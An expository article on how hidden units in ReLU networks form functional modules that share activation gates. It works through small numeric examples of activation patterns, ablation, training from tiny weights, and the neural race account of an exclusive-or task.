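# Functional modularity in ReLU networks: how hidden units form groups that switch on and off with the input

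## Gates, activation patterns and two kinds of modularity

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as scores for what the image shows. Its hidden units do the intermediate calculations. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the rule is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. So for any one input, some hidden units pass on a signal while the others output zero, and which units output zero can change with the input.

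Training often produces groups of hidden units that switch on and off together. Such a group is called a functional module because it behaves like a component of the network, even though the connections do not separate it from the rest of the network. Researchers look for these groups to understand how a trained network reaches its answers, and neuroscientists face much the same problem in the brain.

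### One linear map for each input

If we leave out biases (constants added to each sum) for simplicity, a network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the input weights of one hidden unit, and the corresponding column of W₂ holds that unit's output weights.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, write the activation function as a product, ReLU(z) = step(z)·z, where step(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The step is the unit's gate. It fixes whether the unit contributes, and z fixes how much. Now place the gates for an input x along the diagonal of a matrix D(x), with zeros everywhere else:

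f(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁ x

For a fixed x, D(x) is just a matrix of constants, so W₂D(x)W₁ is an ordinary matrix and the network multiplies x by it. The network as a whole is nonlinear only because D changes from input to input. The list of gates on the diagonal is the activation pattern. Bosca and Ghrist (2026), in *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations*, point out that D is a projection: it keeps some coordinates of the hidden layer and deletes the rest, and applying it twice changes nothing further. (They count a sum of exactly zero as on, whereas the step above counts it as off. The output is the same, since the unit passes on a zero either way.)

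More layers lengthen the product, with one gate matrix per hidden layer, and biases add a constant to each map. Inputs that share an activation pattern fill a flat-sided region of the input space, and the network applies the same map to all of them. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) note in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that without biases these regions are cones, because multiplying an input by a positive number never flips a gate.

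In a small example, a network has four hidden units with input weights (1, 0), (1, 0.2), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). These units connect to a single output with weights 1, 2, 1 and 1, respectively. The example uses four input vectors.

| Input | Unit 1 (1, 0) | Unit 2 (1, 0.2) | Unit 3 (−1, 0) | Unit 4 (0, 1) | Linear map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (3, 1.4) | 4.4 |
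| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0.4) | 2.6 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 |

Each row of gates is the activation pattern for one input, and each column shows which inputs switch on one unit. Units 1 and 2 have identical columns, and unit 3 is on exactly when they are off. Unit 4 is on for one of the two inputs that switch on units 1 and 2, and for one of the two that switch on unit 3.

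All four rows differ, as is often the case in larger networks. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, observe that the number of regions can grow rapidly with depth and that a trained network may have nearly one activation pattern per input. They therefore cluster similar patterns, which sorts the inputs into groups. A functional module is a group of columns instead, and it can exist even when no two inputs share a complete pattern.

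### Why units with the same gate act as one

Units 1 and 2 share a gate, so together they add 1×(1, 0) + 2×(1, 0.2) = (3, 0.4) to the linear map when the gate is 1 and nothing when it is 0. A single unit with input weights (3, 0.4) and output weight 1 could replace the pair. Its sums on the four inputs are 3.4, 2.6, −2.6 and −3.4, so it would be on for the same two inputs and the network's outputs would not change. The pair has six weights (four in, two out), but on these data they affect the outputs only through the two numbers in (3, 0.4).

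Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call two ReLU units synchronized if they fire on the same training data, and sort a hidden layer into blocks of synchronized units. Within a block, the input weights W_in can be replaced by C·W_in and the output weights W_out by W_out·C⁻¹, for any invertible matrix C with no negative entries. The two changes cancel in the product, and the gates don't change because a mixture of positive sums with non-negative coefficients is still positive. A block of k units thus has up to k² directions in which its weights can move without affecting the output. Units 1 and 2 have six weights and four such directions, which leaves the two numbers found above. The way a block's computation is divided among its units is therefore arbitrary, so someone who studies unit 2 alone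 is studying a division that training happened to produce.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect units in real models to be exactly synchronized. They treat units as approximately synchronized if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few data points, in which case the same weight changes increase the loss only slightly.

Units 1 and 2 have matching gates on the four inputs in the data, but not on every possible input. At (0.1, −1), unit 1 has a sum of 0.1 and unit 2 a sum of −0.1, so only unit 1 is on. Their gates differ in two wedges of the plane, each about 11 degrees wide, which together cover about 6 percent of all directions and contain none of the four inputs. Similarly, a small change of weights can break the exact opposition of units 1 and 3 without affecting their gates on the data. Finkel and colleagues prove that in a bias-free network with two inputs and one hidden layer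 of at least two units, the set of patterns found across the whole input space survives every small change of weights only if no two units have input weights that are multiples of each other. Units 1 and 3 violate that condition. Changing unit 3's weights to (−1, 0.1) creates a narrow wedge in which both units are on, yet every gate in the table stays the same.

### Functional and architectural modules

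A 2023 abstract, *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine*, distinguishes architectural from functional modularity. An architectural module is a physical group of neurons explicitly connected to one another, which an experimenter can probe to learn what it responds to. Functional modularity shows only in the behaviour of a subset of neurons, and nothing explicitly encourages it except the learning algorithm acting on the statistics of experience. To study ReLU networks, the abstract translates functional modules into architectural ones using gated deep linear networks, whose linear parts switch on and off according to gates supplied in advance.

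The wiring in the example does not show which hidden units work as a group. The four units have no connections among themselves and all feed the same output, so they can only be grouped by their inputs, which suggest the wrong groups. A diagram of the nonzero connections would pair units 1 and 3 because both receive only the first coordinate, but these units are never on together. It would also separate unit 1 from unit 2, which receives both coordinates, even though they belong to the same group.

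Knowing the exact weights helps identify functional modules but isn't enough, because the modules also depend on the set of inputs. If the data contained only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), unit 4 would have the same gate as units 1 and 2 and would join their module, even though no weight had changed.

The two kinds of module may not coincide in practice. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) contrasts modules found from weights with modules found from activity, and describes the relationship between them as unclear. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), only extreme separation in the wiring produced separate functions.

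### Selectivity, ablation and double dissociation

Finding that some units share a gate shows that they are coupled, but not what the group is selective for or whether the network depends on it. Researchers identify coupling by comparing units with one another across many inputs, selectivity by comparing a group's activity with known properties of those inputs, and dependence by interfering with the network.

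The selectivity of a unit or module is the set of inputs, contexts or tasks for which it is active. Units 1 and 2 are selective for a positive first coordinate, and unit 4 for a positive second coordinate. Real units are rarely selective for a single feature. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes single neurons in the prefrontal cortex that are tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* explains that the mixing can be linear or nonlinear. It is nonlinear when the response to a combination of features is not the sum of the responses to each.

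Unit 2 shows how a ReLU can make the effect of one coordinate depend on the other. Before the ReLU, the unit's sums are 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2, and raising the second coordinate from −1 to 1 always adds 0.4. After the ReLU, the values are 1.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, so the second coordinate matters only when the first is positive. The unit's output is therefore mixed, but its gate on these data depends only on the first coordinate. Anyone describing a unit's selectivity has to specify whether they mean its output or its gate.

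Ablation means silencing units, weights or directions in activity and measuring what the network can no longer do. It is needed because high selectivity alone does not show that a unit is important. In image classifiers, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that silencing most single neurons had little impact on accuracy, and that a neuron's selectivity for a class of images did not predict its impact. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a unit selective for beds barely changed overall accuracy, but that highly selective units were crucial for recognizing specific classes. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measurement. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that it also comes from removing only one unit at a time, and adds that such tests cannot show whether a network needed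 to learn selective units. The algebra of shared gates is a further reason to ablate groups, since a single unit may be an arbitrary slice of its block.

A stricter standard for modularity, double dissociation, comes from the study of brain injury. It requires that damage to one area impairs function A but spares B, while damage to another impairs B but spares A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) also use double dissociation as the test of modularity in artificial networks, and treat selectivity as only a proxy for it.

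The four-unit network passes if inputs with a positive first coordinate count as task A and the others as task B. Silencing units 1 and 2 cuts the outputs on task A from 4.4 and 2.6 to 1 and 0, and does not change the outputs on task B. Silencing unit 3 cuts the outputs on task B from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, and does not change those on task A. Silencing unit 4 lowers an output by 1 in each task.

However, half of that result follows from the table of gates. A unit with a closed gate already outputs zero, so removing it cannot change anything. If two groups are never on together, removing one therefore leaves the other's task intact. The experiment adds only that each task suffers when its own group is removed, which might not happen if other units carried the same signal. Ablation is more informative when groups overlap.

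Some critics hold that inferring modules from a double dissociation presupposes the modularity it is meant to establish. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, a substantial literature also shows double dissociations arising in distributed networks that have no separable components in any strong sense. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two functions are relatively independent than that fully separate parts carry them out.

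Saha and colleagues argue that a network can be modular even if its single units have mixed selectivity. The modules may lie along directions in activity, which are weighted combinations of many units, so a test of individual units can miss them. To look for such modules, they apply a linear transformation to the activity, set some of the new coordinates to zero and transform back. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, silencing directions produced a double dissociation, but silencing individual units did not.

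### Activation functions with no exact zero

Everything so far relies on the ReLU outputting exactly zero for negative sums. Most current language models instead use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and so shrinks negative sums without setting them to zero. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues at Meta trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with each function (*Stochastic activations*, 2025). With ReLU, 94.8 percent of the activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002 percent with SiLU. The ReLU figure overstates how selective the units are, because many of them had almost no input weights left and were dead.

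In a network with a smooth activation function, researchers have to choose what counts as off. With SiLU, unit 1 would output about 0.73 for the input (1, 1) and −0.27 for (−1, 1). A cut-off at a magnitude of 0.5 reproduces the unit's ReLU gate, but a cut-off at 0.1 counts it as on for every input in the table. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a relative rule called top-p, which keeps the largest activations until their magnitudes add up to a fraction p of the total and sets the rest to zero. For the input (1, 1), p = 0.85 sets unit 3 to zero, as ReLU does, but p = 0.9 keeps all four units. They choose the value of p that sets the most activations to zero while the model keeps at least 99 percent of its original score.

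## A small network trained from tiny weights: how hidden units come to share a gate

The weights in the four-unit example were chosen so that units would share gates. Training starts from random weights, and two random units are on and off for the same inputs only by chance. Gradient descent can still make units share a gate. This is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and very small initial weights.

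### The pull on each unit

Write the network as f(x) = Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x), where the vector w_j holds the input weights of unit j and a_j is its output weight. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors over the inputs x_i with targets y_i. With very small steps, the weights follow

dw_j/dt = a_j d_j and da_j/dt = w_j·d_j, where d_j = Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i

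and the sum runs only over the inputs that switch unit j on. An input with a closed gate drops out, because a slight change to w_j leaves the unit's output at zero.

When all the weights are tiny, f(x_i) is close to zero and d_j is roughly the sum of y_i x_i over the unit's active inputs. This sum doesn't depend on the other units, and it depends on unit j only through which inputs open its gate. Two units with the same active inputs are therefore pulled in the same direction if their output weights a_j have the same sign, and in opposite directions if the signs differ.

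A tiny a_j makes the gradient on w_j tiny, but w_j is just as short, so its direction still turns at an ordinary speed. Training with very small steps keeps a_j² − |w_j|² constant for each unit. If the two terms start out equal, a_j cannot pass through zero, so it keeps its sign throughout training.

### Three inputs and four units

The inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have target +1, and (−1, 0) has target −1, so the three vectors y_i x_i are (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0). The table tracks four units whose input and output weights have the same small length. Each three-digit group gives a unit's gates on the three inputs, in the order above.

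| Unit | Sign of a_j | Starting direction | Gates during training | Final direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | (−0.8, 0.6) | 001 → 101 → 100 → 110 | (1, 0) |
| B | + | (−0.28, −0.96) | 011 → 010 → 110 | (1, 0) |
| C | − | (0.6, −0.8) | 110 → 010 → 011 → 001 | (−1, 0) |
| D | − | (−0.28, 0.96) | 101 → 001 | (−1, 0) |

Unit A starts with a negative first weight and is active only for the third input. Its pull is (1, 0), which raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. When the weights reach (−0.3, 0.6), in units of the starting length, the unit also becomes active for the first input, and the pull becomes (2, 0.5). At (0, 0.675) it switches off for the third input, and the pull becomes (1, 0.5). At (0.45, 0.9) it switches on for the second input, and the pull becomes (2, 0). From then on the first weight grows while the second stays at 0.9, so the unit's direction approaches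 (1, 0).

If the starting length is 0.001, unit A adds only about 0.003 to the output by the time it points within one degree of (1, 0). The target is 1, so the loss has hardly changed by then.

Unit D starts with the same gates that A has at its second stage, but its output weight is negative, so the same vector pushes it in the opposite direction. Units that start elsewhere also end up in one of these two directions, except for a unit that points exactly opposite to its pull. For example, a positive unit at exactly (−1, 0) has no sideways pull, so it only shrinks.

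The hidden layer now has two functional modules, one that is on for the first two inputs and one that is on for the third. They do not grow equally fast. The pull on the positive units has length 2 and the pull on the negative units has length 1, so their weights grow like e²ᵗ and eᵗ. From a length of 0.001, a positive unit that already points the right way needs a time of about 3.5 to reach length 1, and a negative one about 7. The network therefore fits the first two inputs while its output on the third is still near zero, and the loss falls in two steps. (A race of this sort between whole pathways matters in the exclusive-or network.)

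### A finite set of directions

The "first turn, then grow" account of training goes back to Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. They divide the space of input weights into sectors, one for each combination of gates on the training data, and note that the pull is the same everywhere in a sector. During the first stage, a positive unit's direction u turns to increase G(u) = Σ y_i ReLU(u·x_i), and a negative unit's direction turns to decrease it. The directions settle at local peaks and troughs of G, whose locations depend only on the data. In the three-input example, G has one peak, with value 2 at (1, 0), and one trough, with value −1 at (−1, 0).

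This implies their theorem that, as the initial weights shrink towards zero, a network of any width ends up computing one of finitely many functions, and that a smaller network with one unit per occupied sector can compute the same function. For K training points on a line, there are 2K + 1 sectors, so the function has at most 2K + 1 kinks.

This is easy to see in the one-dimensional experiments, because each unit has a single kink, the point where its gate flips. Maennel and colleagues trained 200 hidden units on the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with targets 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. From small weights, the network usually connected the points with straight lines, while from larger weights it drew an arbitrary-looking curve through them. The kinks moved along the input axis and gathered at a few positions while the loss stayed almost flat. In another experiment, where the training points came from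 a W-shaped function, the kinks gathered at its corners regardless of the number of points.

The evidence from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, is less direct. These experiments compared ordinary training with a greedy procedure that adds and trains one unit at a time, to approximate training from infinitely small initial weights. With many training images, the two reached similar test accuracy, and the greedy networks used very few units relative to the number of images. With fewer images, ordinary training did clearly better, so the idealized account leaves something out. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether units in the ordinary network had lined up.

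The limit of zero initial weights also exaggerates how closely the units align in some cases. If every target is positive and the inputs are close enough together, G has a single peak, every useful unit moves to it, and the network collapses to one unit that cannot fit the data. With small but nonzero initial weights, some units have not yet reached the peak when the loss begins to fall, and these can fit the remaining error.

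### When gates can change only one way

A result that holds in the limit of small initial weights doesn't specify how small the weights must be. The turning has to finish before the outputs grow, and Maennel and colleagues bound the time it takes only in an idealized model that treats the outputs as exactly zero. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, work out both the time and the necessary size of the initial weights for data in which any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Equivalently, all the vectors y_i x_i lie within 90 degrees of one another. The three-input example meets this condition because the inner products of its vectors are 0.75, 1 and 1.

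For the proof, suppose a positive unit's gate is about to flip on input i, so its sum there is exactly zero. The unit's pull is a sum of vectors y_k x_k, all of which have a positive inner product with y_i x_i, so the unit is moving towards y_i x_i. This means the gate is opening if the label is +1 and closing if it is −1. A positive unit can therefore gain positive examples and lose negative ones, but never the reverse, and a negative unit does the opposite. All the gate sequences in the table follow this rule.

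With n examples, a unit can thus change its gates at most n times. Min and colleagues also bound the time between changes, and find that all units settle within a time of order (log n)/√μ, where μ is the smallest cosine between any two of the vectors y_i x_i (0.6 in the example). Each unit is then either on for exactly the examples of its own label or dead, meaning that it is off for every example and gets no further updates. The live units form two groups, and since their gates no longer change, each group behaves as a linear network on its own examples.

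The result requires initial weights that shrink exponentially as the number of examples grows, but larger ones seem to work in practice. Min and colleagues trained 50 hidden units to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with initial weights of around 10⁻⁶. They first subtracted the average image, because raw pixels are never negative, so no two raw images can have a negative inner product. The units lined up with one digit or the other after about 2,000 steps, and their weights began to grow after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened somewhat, which Min and colleagues attribute to pairs of images that break the assumption.

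Whether units come to share a gate depends heavily on the data. When all the inputs are orthogonal, an update from one input doesn't change a unit's sum for any other, so a closed gate can never open. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for vanishingly small initial weights. The loss goes through long plateaus, and at the end of each one a single unit grows and fits all the remaining examples for which it is active. In a test with six units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the paper's algorithm had predicted without any training. But the inputs for which a unit is active are just those left from the random set it started with. The units change in steps without forming groups that share a gate, so tiny initial weights are not enough on their own to produce such groups.

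Regression with several units of the same sign can be even more complicated. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports simulations in which examples did not reliably stay active for a unit during training, and the activation patterns became too unstable to analyze with the paper's method.

### Which units in a group do the work

Synchronized units in a block can divide their work in many ways that give the same output, so Bushnaq and colleagues' algebra does not determine which division a network ends up with. Two studies from 2026 show that the initial weights determine it.

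Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) train a network to reproduce a linear function θ·x on normally distributed inputs, updating both layers on one example at a time. Two hidden units are enough, one pointing along θ and the other along −θ. The three-input example ends the same way, with an output equal to the input's first coordinate. With four or more units, there are infinitely many other exact solutions, and training that started at one of them would stay there. But in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras and colleagues prove that when training starts from small enough weights, every unit ends up close to θ or −θ.

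A unit's share of its group's output is roughly proportional to the square of a sum: the initial |a_j| plus the component of the initial w_j along the direction that w_j eventually takes. Suppose two units start at equal size, with balanced input and output weights. If the first starts aligned with that direction and the second starts at a right angle to it, the first ends with about four times the share of the second. Both grow at the same rate once aligned, so the early difference persists.

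Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, produces a much more lopsided division. Multiplying a unit's output weight by a positive number and dividing its input weights by the same number changes how the unit trains without changing what it computes. This is because a large output weight and small input weights make the direction of the input weights turn quickly.

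In Wang's main example, eight units start with the same direction and the same contribution, 1/8, and the target is a single ReLU unit pointing in a different direction. In one version, all eight have the same ratio of output to input weight, so they turn together and share the target equally. In the other, one unit has an output weight of about 5.7 and input weights of length 0.022, and the remaining seven have these sizes swapped. The first unit initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. Once it reaches the target direction, the error shrinks and almost none is left to turn the other seven. Because they still point the wrong way, their contribution would add error, so it decays to zero, and the network ends with the same function as in the first version.

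Wang proves this for one target unit, normally distributed inputs, a starting angle of at most 60 degrees and a large enough imbalance. In another experiment with two target units, moving the favourable ratio from units 1 and 4 to units 2 and 3 changed which units learned the two features in all 20 random starts. The change was less complete when both favoured units began nearer the same target, because other units could then keep part of the second feature.

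The initial weights here are not tiny in the earlier sense, so the result doesn't describe the usual first stage of training. A redundant unit in this experiment loses its output weight but keeps large input weights. Because it still switches on and off, someone looking for modules could mistake it for an active member of a group, even though silencing it would not change the network's output.

### The first escape in deeper networks

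With more than one hidden layer, a unit's inputs can change during training, so we can no longer treat the units as turning separately in a fixed landscape. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe the extension of early alignment beyond two layers as widely open. The existing result covers only how the weights first move.

A network with all weights at zero is at a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes but some directions lead downhill. A network with tiny weights stays near this point until its weights grow along one of these escape directions. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that along the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the later layers are close to rank one, meaning that each of these layers turns every input into nearly a multiple of one fixed vector. The part of the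 matrix that is not rank one, as a share of the matrix's squared size, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer's position.

If the activity of a ReLU layer had exactly rank one, every unit would either be silent on all inputs or be on for the same inputs as all the other live units, so the whole layer would be one functional module.

The early layers can have a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points evenly around a circle, give them alternating targets and train a network with three weight layers. The fastest escape with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414, but an escape that uses four first-layer units, pointing up, down, left and right, has speed 0.5. In their simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster escape. A six-layer network trained on MNIST had one dominant direction in each layer after the first drop in loss, most clearly in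 layers 4 to 6, and a second direction appeared towards the end of training.

The theorem does not cover two remaining conjectures: that gradient descent in wide networks generally finds the fastest escape, and that later plateaus add directions in the same orderly way.

### Rich and lazy learning

The training described above is an example of rich learning, which reshapes the hidden units. Large initial weights tend to produce lazy learning, in which the network fits the data while its hidden units barely change.

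For example, suppose unit A starts with input weights (−8, 6) and output weight 10. Raising its first weight by 0.1 changes its output on the third input by 1, as much as the whole target, but that weight would have to rise by 5 to open the unit's gate on the first input. In a wide network, many such units can each make a slight correction, which removes the error long before the weights have moved far enough to flip most gates. Each unit therefore keeps roughly its random initial gates, and any two units agree only about as often as they would by chance. By contrast, tiny initial weights have to grow about a thousandfold to produce any useful output, and the data determine almost all of that growth.

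The scale of the output matters as well as the scale of the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that scaling down a network's output promotes rich learning and scaling it up promotes lazy learning, including at ordinary widths. The choice of scale also affects which solutions networks find when a context cue changes the task.

Lazy networks can stop being lazy if they train for long enough. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) describes a network of 100 hidden units trained with a very weak penalty on large weights. When the initial weights were small, the hidden weight matrix collapsed onto a few directions in under 1,000 passes through the data, but a similar collapse took around ten million passes when they were large.

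*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains the delay. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, has little effect while the network is fitting the data. Afterwards it keeps the error slightly above zero, and this remaining error acts on the units much as the full targets do at the start of training from tiny weights. In the paper's main experiment, 200 units had fitted four training points by pass 447, but their directions were still scattered. The sizes of the weights levelled off around pass 16,000, and by pass 80,000 the surviving units had formed tight groups.

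## Exclusive-or: two groups of units or four

The exclusive-or of two inputs is true when exactly one of them is true. If each input is 1 or −1, the target is +1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and −1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No linear map fits these four points, even with a constant added to its output. The two inputs in each pair add up to (0, 0), so the outputs add up to the same number for both pairs, but the targets add up to 2 for the first pair and −2 for the second.

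A ReLU network can fit the points by using different hidden units for different points. Jarvis and colleagues add a third input that separates the two classes by itself, so the network can use either one group of units per class or one group per point. They predict which grouping it will use from a theory of learning speed that Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) developed in *The Neural Race Reduction*.

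### A linear network with gates

In a gated deep linear network, every layer is linear, and gates switch parts of the network on or off for each input. A pathway is one route from input to output. With one hidden layer, pathway p has input weights W₁ₚ, output weights W₂ₚ and a gate gₚ(x) that is 0 or 1, and the network computes

f(x) = Σₚ gₚ(x) W₂ₚ W₁ₚ x

This is the ReLU formula W₂D(x)W₁x with the hidden units sorted by gate, except that the experimenter fixes the gates in advance as part of the dataset, while a ReLU network computes them from W₁x. The gates make the network nonlinear, so it can solve exclusive-or if a different pathway is on for each point.

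### What a pathway learns from

Take the loss to be half the squared error, averaged over the examples, and let gradient descent take very small steps. Changing W₁ₚ affects the output only when gₚ is 1, so

τ dW₁ₚ/dt = W₂ₚᵀ ⟨gₚ (y − f(x)) xᵀ⟩

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over all examples, ᵀ marks a transpose and τ sets the time scale. The equation for W₂ₚ contains the same average, multiplied by W₁ₚᵀ on the right. Now write Wⱼ for the product W₂ⱼW₁ⱼ and substitute the formula for f(x):

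⟨gₚ (y − f(x)) xᵀ⟩ = ⟨gₚ y xᵀ⟩ − Σⱼ Wⱼ ⟨gⱼ gₚ x xᵀ⟩

The first term on the right is the input-output correlation, which measures how the targets vary with the inputs over the examples that switch on pathway p. The other averages are input correlations, and the one for pathway j covers only the examples that switch on both j and p. The gates appear only in these averages.

A pathway therefore learns just as a linear network would if it were trained only on the examples that switch the pathway on, which are the pathway's effective dataset. If a second pathway is on for some of the same examples, the first learns only the part of the target that the second's output doesn't account for. Because the gates never change, these averages are fixed before training starts, whereas in a ReLU network they would change whenever a gate flipped.

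Saxe and colleagues give an example in which two inputs take random values between −1 and 1, and the context determines which one the network should output. A single pathway that is always on learns the weights (½, ½), a compromise between the two rules. If each context has its own pathway, the first pathway's effective dataset contains only examples whose target is the first input. That pathway learns (1, 0) and the other learns (0, 1), so the network makes no errors.

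### The learning curve of a single mode

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into modes. Each mode links one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. In the exclusive-or task, the output is a single number, so a pathway's input-output correlation is a row vector and has one mode. The mode's singular value s is the length of that vector, and its input direction is a unit vector v.

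Two assumptions make the equations solvable. The first is that multiplying v by the pathway's input correlation only rescales it, by a factor d. The second is that the weights are aligned: the input weights respond only to direction v, with strength b₁, and the output weights pass on the result with strength b₂. If no other pathway is on for the same examples, the matrix equations shrink to

τ db₁/dt = b₂(s − b₁b₂d) and τ db₂/dt = b₁(s − b₁b₂d)

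Weights that start small have roughly equal strengths, so we can set b₁ = b₂ and follow the product a = b₁b₂. It obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − ad), and from a starting value a₀ the solution is

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 + (s/(da₀) − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

This is an S-shaped curve. While a is tiny, the term ad hardly matters and a grows like e^(2st/τ). It then levels off at s/d, the best linear fit to the effective dataset. It reaches half that value at time (τ/2s) ln(s/(da₀) − 1). Because d and a₀ appear only inside the logarithm, this time is roughly inversely proportional to s, and d mainly determines the final value.

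### What makes a pathway fast

With several outputs there are several modes, and in larger networks pathways can share weights. Saxe and colleagues show that if the weights start out aligned, the modes don't mix, and the strengths Bₑ of the weights on a connection e follow

τ dBₑ/dt = Σₚ Bₚ\ₑ [S(p) − Σⱼ Bⱼ D(j, p)]

This equation is the neural race reduction. S(p) and D(j, p) contain the singular values of the correlations above, Bⱼ is the combined strength of pathway j, and Bₚ\ₑ is the product of the strengths along pathway p with connection e left out. The sum over p includes every pathway that uses connection e.

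A pathway learns faster if its input-output correlation is stronger, and a set of weights learns faster if more pathways run through it.

To study the second factor, Saxe and colleagues used a routing task with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. A signal may have to travel from any input group to any output group, so there are M² routes. Each route could have its own hidden weights, or several routes could share them. If P routes share each set of hidden weights, the strength B₂ of these weights and the strength B₁ of the input and output weights follow

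τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² [S − B₂B₁²D] and τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁ [S − B₂B₁²D]

With M = 10, going from separate hidden weights (P = 1) to fully shared ones (P = 100) multiplies the first rate by 100 and the second by 10. In a network that could use either kind of pathway, the shared ones fit the data first and leave little error for the others to learn from. This competition is the race in the paper's title.

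The solution a network learns also affects which routes it can handle after training. When each input group was trained with at least about 40 percent of the output groups, the network reliably learned the shared solution and also handled routes it had never trained on. The same threshold appeared with rotated or scrambled images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With large initial weights, networks still learned the trained routes but failed on the others.

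In the exclusive-or task, each weight belongs to only one pathway, so the race depends on the strength of the correlations.

### Two gatings for the same four points

In Jarvis and colleagues' version of the task, the points (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ) have target +1, and the points (1, 1, −Δ) and (−1, −1, −Δ) have target −1. The first two coordinates form the exclusive-or problem. The third separates the classes by a gap of 2Δ, so a linear map can solve the task whenever Δ is positive.

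The first gating has two groups, one for each class. For the positive class, the input-output correlation is

¼[(1, −1, Δ) + (−1, 1, Δ)] = (0, 0, Δ/2)

The first two coordinates cancel, so the pathway learns only from the third and has singular value Δ/2. The calculation for the negative class is the same apart from signs.

The second gating has four groups, one for each point. The correlation for the first point is ¼(1, −1, Δ), which has length √(2 + Δ²)/4, and the other three points give the same length. Each pathway learns from only one example, half as many as a class pathway, but no coordinates cancel. In a class pathway, the coordinates in which the two examples differ cancel.

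The two gatings have equal singular values when Δ/2 = √(2 + Δ²)/4, which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The four-group network should learn faster below this value, and the two-group network should learn faster above it.

The input factor d is Δ²/2 for two groups and (2 + Δ²)/4 for four. (Jarvis and colleagues' appendix gives a quarter of the second value, which would make the final loss negative, but the crossover doesn't depend on d.) For both gatings, the loss during training is ½(1 − ad/s)² and ends at zero. The table shows how long each takes, in units of τ, to go from the initial loss of 0.5 to 0.2 if every pathway starts at a₀ = 10⁻⁸.

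| Δ | Singular value, two groups | Singular value, four groups | Time, two groups | Time, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | never | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 22.1 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 17.9 | 20.0 |

At Δ = 0.816, the times still differ slightly because of the logarithm. With this a₀, they are equal at Δ ≈ 0.86, and the crossover moves towards √(2/3) as the initial weights shrink.

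### Which gating the ReLU network follows

Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units on this task from tiny initial weights, across a range of Δ values. They measured the time each network took to reach a loss of 0.2 and compared it with the times calculated for the two gatings. The ReLU network behaved like the faster gating on both sides of the crossover, and its whole loss curve matched the curve calculated for that gating.

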